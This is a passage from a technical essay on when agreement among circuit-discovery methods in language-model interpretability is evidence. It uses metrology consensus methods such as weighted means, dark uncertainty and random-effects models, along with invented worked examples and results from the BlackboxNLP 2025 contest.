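The new entry is never worse than the baseline in the first row and is clearly better on multiple choice. Compared with the baseline in the second row, it is slightly worse on both IOI tasks and slightly better on the third. The difference between the rows looks like a copying error, not a disagreement between measurements, but it changes the comparison. Readers could settle such questions if organisers published every team's raw result files.

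Many combinations of model and task also lack results from some teams. One team covered nine of the eleven combinations, but only the three that the contest required have results from all three teams. Arad and colleagues suggest that limits on memory, running time or access to hardware may explain the gaps. A round robin can avoid such gaps by asking for fewer combinations and requiring every team to cover all of them.

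A modest change to the contest would have separated the effects of methods from those of teams. If each of the three teams had also run one method from each of the other two, working from a written description, the three required combinations would have had nine results each instead of three. Three teams would still have given only a rough estimate of the between-team variance, but the organisers could have told whether a method's score depended on who ran it.

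## When agreement is evidence, and how to compute a consensus

Researchers often treat agreement between explanation methods as a sign that the explanations are good. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorts the measures into 41 groups. Measures in one group score an explanation by how closely it matches the results of other methods. The survey's online version, from the German research centre DFKI, lists 19 studies in this group. Some compare a method with one the researchers already trust, often SHAP. Seven compute the similarity among several methods and assume that high agreement means a reliable explanation.

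Dembinsky and colleagues point out that direct checks are hard because they require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. But the DFKI entry also cites a 2020 warning by Kumar and colleagues that checking one method against another may pass on biases that both share. Agreement is good evidence only if the methods' errors are independent.

### Why independence matters

Suppose two methods each name the most important of ten features, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong features, both are right on 36% of inputs and name the same wrong feature on 1.8%. When they agree, they are therefore right 95% of the time.

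Now suppose the methods share an approximation, so that on some inputs the second method always gives the same answer as the first, right or wrong.

| Inputs where the second method repeats the first | How often they match | How often they are right when they match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 95% |
| Half | 69% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 60% |

As two methods become less independent, they agree more often, but each agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. A high rate of agreement can therefore mean either that both methods are accurate or that they are nearly the same method.

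Averaging has the same limitation. If n results have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ρ = 0.9, three methods are worth 1.07 independent ones, and no number of methods is worth more than 1/0.9, or 1.11.

### Computing a consensus

National metrology institutes need a consensus value when they compare their measurements of the same object and nobody knows its true value. *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data* (Bich, Cox and colleagues, 2002) sets out a procedure for computing one, which Cox (2002) published in a journal article, *The evaluation of key comparison data*. One condition is that each institute measures independently of the others.

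In an invented example from circuit discovery, four methods estimate the size of one edge's average patching score, each from its own sample of prompts. The uncertainties are standard errors.

| Method | Score | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Exact patching | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The procedure begins with a weighted mean, in which more precise results count for more. Each result x with uncertainty u gets the weight w = 1/u², and

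weighted mean = Σwx / Σw, with uncertainty 1/√Σw.

The weights here are 2,500, 2,500, 1,111 and 2,500, so the mean is 2,217/8,611 = 0.257 and its uncertainty is 0.011.

The next step is to test whether the results scatter more than their uncertainties allow:

Q = Σw(x − weighted mean)².

If the stated uncertainties are right, Q should be about n − 1, which is 3 in the example, and should exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. Q is actually 89, and exact patching contributes 62 of that, so the stated uncertainty of 0.011 is far too small.

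The missing part is called dark uncertainty, a term that Thompson and Ellison introduced in 2011. Researchers can see it only by comparing results, because each result looks precise by itself. The usual remedy is a random-effects model, which assumes that every method has an extra error of its own, drawn at random with standard deviation τ. DerSimonian and Laird's estimate of τ, originally for combining clinical trials, is

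τ² = (Q − (n − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw).

In the example, τ² = 86.4/6,290 = 0.0137, so τ = 0.117, about six times most of the stated uncertainties. Adding τ² to each u² makes the recomputed weights nearly equal, and the consensus becomes 0.27 ± 0.06.

Another way to treat the excess scatter is to multiply the uncertainty of the weighted mean by the Birge ratio, √(Q/(n − 1)), which leaves the mean itself unchanged. The NIST Consensus Builder, a web tool with a manual from NIST (2020), offers DerSimonian and Laird's method, a Bayesian random-effects model, and a linear pool, which mixes the probability distributions of the separate results. A second web tool, the NIST Decision Tree, uses a series of tests to help the user choose a model. The table shows the results of several procedures for the example.

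| Procedure | Consensus |
|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.257 ± 0.011 |
| Weighted mean, enlarged by the Birge ratio of 5.5 | 0.257 ± 0.059 |
| DerSimonian and Laird | 0.267 ± 0.060 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.268 ± 0.100 |
| Median | 0.315 |
| Weighted mean without exact patching | 0.322 ± 0.013 |

### An outlier that is right

All of these values are wrong. The other three methods are fast approximations of exact patching, so exact patching gives the right answer apart from sampling error, and the true score is close to 0.10. The three approximations agree because they all rely on gradients and, in this example, overestimate the edge's score by about the same amount.

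The procedures most resistant to outliers do worst. Bich and colleagues suggest the median as a fallback when some results are discrepant, but it works only if most of the results are sound. Dropping exact patching as an outlier is even worse. The remaining three results easily pass the consistency test, with a Q of 2.1 on 2 degrees of freedom and an estimated dark uncertainty of only 0.005, so the consensus value looks precise even though it is three times too large.

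Even the random-effects model's usual 95% interval, two standard uncertainties either side of the estimate, runs from 0.15 to 0.39 and misses the true value of 0.10. A wider interval that allows for having only four results runs from 0.08 to 0.46 and just includes it. The linear pool is more helpful because of the shape of its distribution, rather than its average. A plot shows two separate peaks, near 0.10 and 0.32, so there are two groups of results to explain.

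Scores for individual participants can mislead in the same way. Organisers of laboratory comparisons commonly use two:

- z = (result − reference value)/σ, where σ is a spread that the organisers consider acceptable. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond ±3 is not.
- Eₙ = (result − reference value)/(2 × the standard uncertainty of the difference). A value beyond ±1 means that the difference is larger than the stated uncertainties explain.

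For Eₙ, the squared uncertainty of the difference between a result and the reference value is normally the sum of their squared uncertainties. If the reference value is a weighted mean that includes the result, the two are correlated, so the squared uncertainty of the difference is the result's squared uncertainty minus the mean's. The table uses an invented σ of 0.05.

| Method | z, against the weighted mean | Eₙ, against the weighted mean | Eₙ, against exact patching |
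|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | +0.9 | +1.3 | +3.5 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | +1.7 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | +1.5 | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Exact patching | −3.1 | −4.7 | – |

The three inaccurate methods have satisfactory z scores, while exact patching, the accurate method, fails. Eₙ at least flags all four results, but it still ranks exact patching last.

Guidance from CCQM (2013), the international committee for measurement in chemistry and biology, does not allow organisers to remove a result from the candidates just because it fails an outlier test, since a correct value may look anomalous among poorer ones. Organisers need evidence of a mistake, or the participant's decision to withdraw.

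Under the guidance, the organisers also decide, before looking at the results, which participants are qualified to contribute to the reference value. If only one is qualified, its result becomes the reference value. In the invented case, exact patching is the only one of the four methods that measures the quantity directly, so its result of 0.10 ± 0.02 becomes the reference value without averaging.

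### Shared errors in measurements of gravity and linewidth

Measurements of the gravitational constant, G, also disagree by more than their stated uncertainties can explain. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value*, analysed 16 of them. The standard deviation of the values was 4.2 times the typical stated uncertainty, and Q was 198 on 15 degrees of freedom. Merkatas and colleagues conclude that either the experiments measured different quantities or their stated uncertainties leave something out. Interpretability researchers have to choose between the same two explanations when methods disagree by more than sampling error.

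Some errors in the measurements of G affected only one experiment. For example, a team at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) had accidentally applied the same correction twice. Other errors affected a whole type of experiment. Three of the 16 results needed adjustments related to the imperfect elasticity of the fibre that suspends the masses, and each adjustment slightly lowered the published value. Agreement among experiments that shared this error could not have revealed it.

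A standard random-effects model adds the same dark uncertainty to every result. Merkatas and colleagues consider this too harsh on values close to the consensus, so they also propose a model that gives each result its own amount, partly according to its distance from the consensus. This model is reasonable if most results are roughly right. In the four-score example, it would probably assign little dark uncertainty to the three EAP variants and a lot to exact patching, which would move the consensus further from the truth.

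Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, measured G again with a balance that BIPM had built about thirty years earlier. Their value was 0.028% lower than BIPM's, a difference more than ten times the uncertainty that BIPM had stated. Results from a shared apparatus can therefore disagree, but they still may not be independent, which affects how researchers should count them.

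Vineet Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, tested whether NIST's new result fits the earlier record. In the main analysis, Kumar excluded BIPM's result from that record because it came from closely related apparatus. NIST had reported four values, from two test-mass materials in two modes of operation, but Kumar treated them as one measurement because they shared a fibre, source masses and calibration.

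Whether the new NIST values fitted the record depended on the uncertainty assumed for them. They fitted (p = 0.38) when Kumar enlarged that uncertainty by a factor of about three, the same factor the older results needed, but not when Kumar left it unchanged (p = 0.0000002). Anyone claiming that a new method "agrees with the literature" should likewise state how much unexplained error they allow.

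Kumar also shows how to look for an error that a group of results may share. The two modes of operation gave torques that differed by about 1.9 piconewton metres with both copper and sapphire, although the torque on copper was more than twice that on sapphire. A fixed offset explained these differences well, but an error proportional to the torque did not. The differences alone do not show which mode is wrong, but they narrow down the possible faults.

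Interpretability researchers can do something similar by changing a setting that should not affect the answer. If EAP-IG's score for an edge changes when the number of steps rises from 5 to 50, the five-step estimate was inaccurate. A score that stays the same may still contain other errors, because EAP-IG only approximates patching, even with unlimited steps.

Combining methods can give a larger uncertainty than any one of them reports, though in semiconductor manufacturing the temptation is to combine them to claim a smaller one. *Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) re-examined measurements of lines about 13 nanometres wide. Two kinds of electron microscopy gave 12.9 ± 0.3 and 13.4 ± 0.2 nanometres, and X-ray scattering gave 12.6 ± 0.3, all at 95% coverage. A random-effects model gave a consensus of 13.0 ± 0.8 nanometres, with a dark uncertainty of 0.5.

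A weighted mean of the rounded figures would be about 13.1 ± 0.15 nanometres. An industry roadmap has set a target of ±0.17 nanometres by 2028 and recommends combining methods to reach it. The weighted mean would therefore appear to meet the target, but only because it ignores the disagreement. Allowing for the disagreement gives an uncertainty almost five times the target.

Passing a consistency test would not make the smaller figure safe to use. Dixson and colleagues found that adding 0.25 nanometres of uncertainty to each result, half of the estimated dark uncertainty, was enough for the results to pass. With only three results, the test has little power to detect inconsistency. They also note that the random-effects model assumes independent errors, and that "any error in common among individual results is unobservable". Dark uncertainty is therefore a lower bound on what the stated uncertainties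 leave out.

### Measuring how independent the methods are

In interpretability, shared errors are easier to observe, because researchers can compute the exact answer for many edges. They could pick 300 edges at random, patch each one exactly on the same prompts that the fast methods used, and subtract the exact scores from each method's estimates to get its errors. The correlation between two methods' errors would show how independent those errors are. With 1,000 prompt pairs, this takes about 600,000 model runs, less than 1% of the runs needed to patch every edge in GPT-2 small.

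The exact scores need to come from the same prompts as the methods' estimates. Otherwise, their sampling error would enter every subtraction and make the methods' errors look more correlated than they are. Oversampling edges with high estimated scores would also be sensible, since most edges have almost no effect and a circuit depends on the rest.

Once researchers know the correlations, they can include them in the consensus calculation. *A Model-Based Approach to Key Comparison Data Evaluation* (Chunovkina and Cox, 2003) discusses comparisons with correlated results. A cruder solution is to count each family of methods once. In the four-score example, the EAP family then contributes a single result of 0.32, and the random-effects consensus with exact patching is 0.21 ± 0.11. That interval easily includes the true score, but it is so wide that the consensus is not very informative. The earlier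 figures were more precise because the calculation counted one error three times.

### What averaging achieved in the 2025 contest

Averaging the scores of several methods can still help in practice, according to some evidence from the BlackboxNLP 2025 contest. Mondorf and colleagues combined the edge scores of EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. They also started edge pruning from EAP-IG's scores, then averaged the result with the three EAP variants. They tried taking the highest score for each edge, which resembles a union of circuits, and the lowest, which resembles an intersection, but the plain mean worked best.

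The table gives averages over the three required tasks on the private test set. CPR is higher when circuits perform the task well, and CMD is lower when they behave like the full model.

| Method | Mean CPR | Mean CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings (baseline) | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP variants | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

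Averaging the three related methods brought no overall gain over the baseline, which is the best of the three. Arad and colleagues list a mean CPR on these tasks of 0.77 for EAP alone and 1.41 for the other version of EAP-IG. The lack of gain is what one would expect if the methods share most of their errors. But the average still did about as well as its best member, which is useful when you don't know in advance which method is best.

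The mean also hides differences between tasks. Averaging the three variants raised CPR on IOI from 1.89 to 2.11 in GPT-2 small and from 1.73 to 1.88 in Qwen-2.5. It lowered CPR on multiple-choice questions from 1.15 to 0.79, but that test set has only 50 questions.

The average of all four methods did better, with a CPR of 1.83. This is only weak evidence that adding a different kind of method helps, because edge pruning alone achieved two-thirds of the gain over the baseline and was not independent of the other methods. It started from EAP-IG's scores, and on both Qwen tasks it also kept EAP-IG's classification of each edge as helping or hindering the right answer.

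The scale of the scores may matter as well. Mondorf and colleagues restored the missing signs to edge pruning's masks before averaging the masks with the EAP scores, but they describe no rescaling. If the masks were much larger than the EAP scores, the average would mostly follow edge pruning, and EAP would mainly affect the order of edges with similar masks. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is naive and that a better scheme might improve the results.

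Mondorf and colleagues tuned edge pruning to minimise CMD minus CPR. CPR was above 1 and CMD only a few hundredths, so this target depended mostly on CPR, and it is not surprising that CPR rose while CMD stayed at 0.03. A CPR of 1.83 also means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. The contest therefore shows that averaging can find edges that help performance, but not that it gives a truer account of the model.

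By this standard, exact patching scores lower than the baseline, even though the baseline only approximates it. Arad and colleagues list CPRs for exact patching of 2.30 on IOI in GPT-2 small, 1.21 on IOI in Qwen and 0.85 on multiple choice, for a mean of 1.45. Exact patching is the right reference for the effect of a single edge, but not for how well many edges work together.

Another entry in the contest used agreement across samples instead of methods. Arad and colleagues report that Nikankin and colleagues recomputed EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the training data and discarded edges whose sign kept changing. This removes edges whose direction is uncertain, but it keeps edges that EAP-IG scores wrongly in the same way on every sample.

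In *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, Pirie weights each feature attribution method by its robustness, meaning how stable its explanations are as the input changes. The weighted average and the plain mean were the most faithful of the combinations tested, ahead of the median and of choosing the most robust method. But robustness is a risky basis for weights, because a method that makes the same mistake on every similar input is perfectly robust.

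### A consensus circuit

Circuits are sets of edges, so a weighted mean does not apply to them directly. The simplest equivalent is an inclusion frequency, the share of circuits that contain each edge. To stop a large family of methods from outvoting the others, researchers can calculate it in stages:

1. Run each method several times with different prompts and seeds, keeping the circuit size and the question the same.
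2. For each edge, compute the share of each method's circuits that contain it.
3. Average these shares within each family of methods.
4. Average the results across families.

Here are invented shares for four edges. The EAP family has three members, and ACDC and edge pruning each count as a separate family.

| Edge | EAP, and the two versions of EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge pruning | Average over five methods | Average over three families |
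|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| b | 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| c | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| d | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the consensus circuit keeps every edge with a frequency above 0.5, it includes edge b but not edge c when we count by method, and c but not b when we count by family. Neither rule proves which edge belongs in the circuit, but the support for b comes from methods that share an approximation, while the support for c comes from two procedures that work differently.

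Every method includes edge d about half the time, which could happen if the model has two equally good circuits and only one of them uses d, or if d's score lies close to the cut-off. Edge b has a similar average over the five methods, but the families differ sharply in how often they include it. Researchers should therefore publish the separate shares as well as the average.

The result also depends on how methods are grouped into families. EAP and its variants clearly belong together, and methods that replace the ordinary gradient with relevance propagation are probably close relatives. Feldhus and colleagues compared two methods that differed only in this way, and they agreed far more with each other than with ACDC. Edge pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores belongs only partly to this family. Since a different grouping can change the consensus, researchers should choose the families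 before they see the results, just as CCQM organisers choose the qualified participants in advance. Measured error correlations would be a better basis for this choice than the methods' names.

Agreement between families is striking when circuits are sparse. Suppose that three families each return a circuit with 1% of GPT-2 small's edges. If the circuits were random and independent, the expected number of edges in all three would be

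32,491 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.03.

Even two or three common edges would be far more than expected by chance. But the methods could share a bias toward certain edges, such as those from the input to the first MLP, so researchers should check whether the same edges also appear in the consensus for an unrelated task.

An inclusion frequency of 0.9 means that the chosen methods select an edge 90% of the time, not that the edge has a 90% chance of belonging to the mechanism. A consensus circuit may not work, because a majority vote can keep half of one good circuit and half of another. Researchers should run it like any other circuit and compare its faithfulness with that of the individual circuits at the same size.

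### When to report no consensus

Sometimes it is better to publish the results separately than to combine them. CCQM considers it prudent to abandon a reference value when the results are severely inconsistent, for example when their uncertainty intervals do not overlap or the results fall into several conflicting groups. The four-score example meets both conditions, since the 95% interval for exact patching ends at 0.14 and the lowest of the other intervals begins at 0.26.

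For interpretability, a study should report no consensus if any of these applies:

- The methods aim at different quantities, such as the effect of removing an edge and the effect of restoring it. An average of the two answers neither question.
- All the methods come from one family. Their agreement then shows that the family is consistent, and researchers should report it as that.
- The families split into groups with high agreement inside each group and little between them.
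- The combined circuit is clearly less faithful than the circuits that went into it.

A split between families at least identifies which edges to check. In the invented table, exact patching of b and c would show whether the EAP family has misestimated their individual effects. If the exact scores match EAP's on both edges, ACDC and edge pruning are probably responding to interactions between edges, which researchers can test by patching b and c together.
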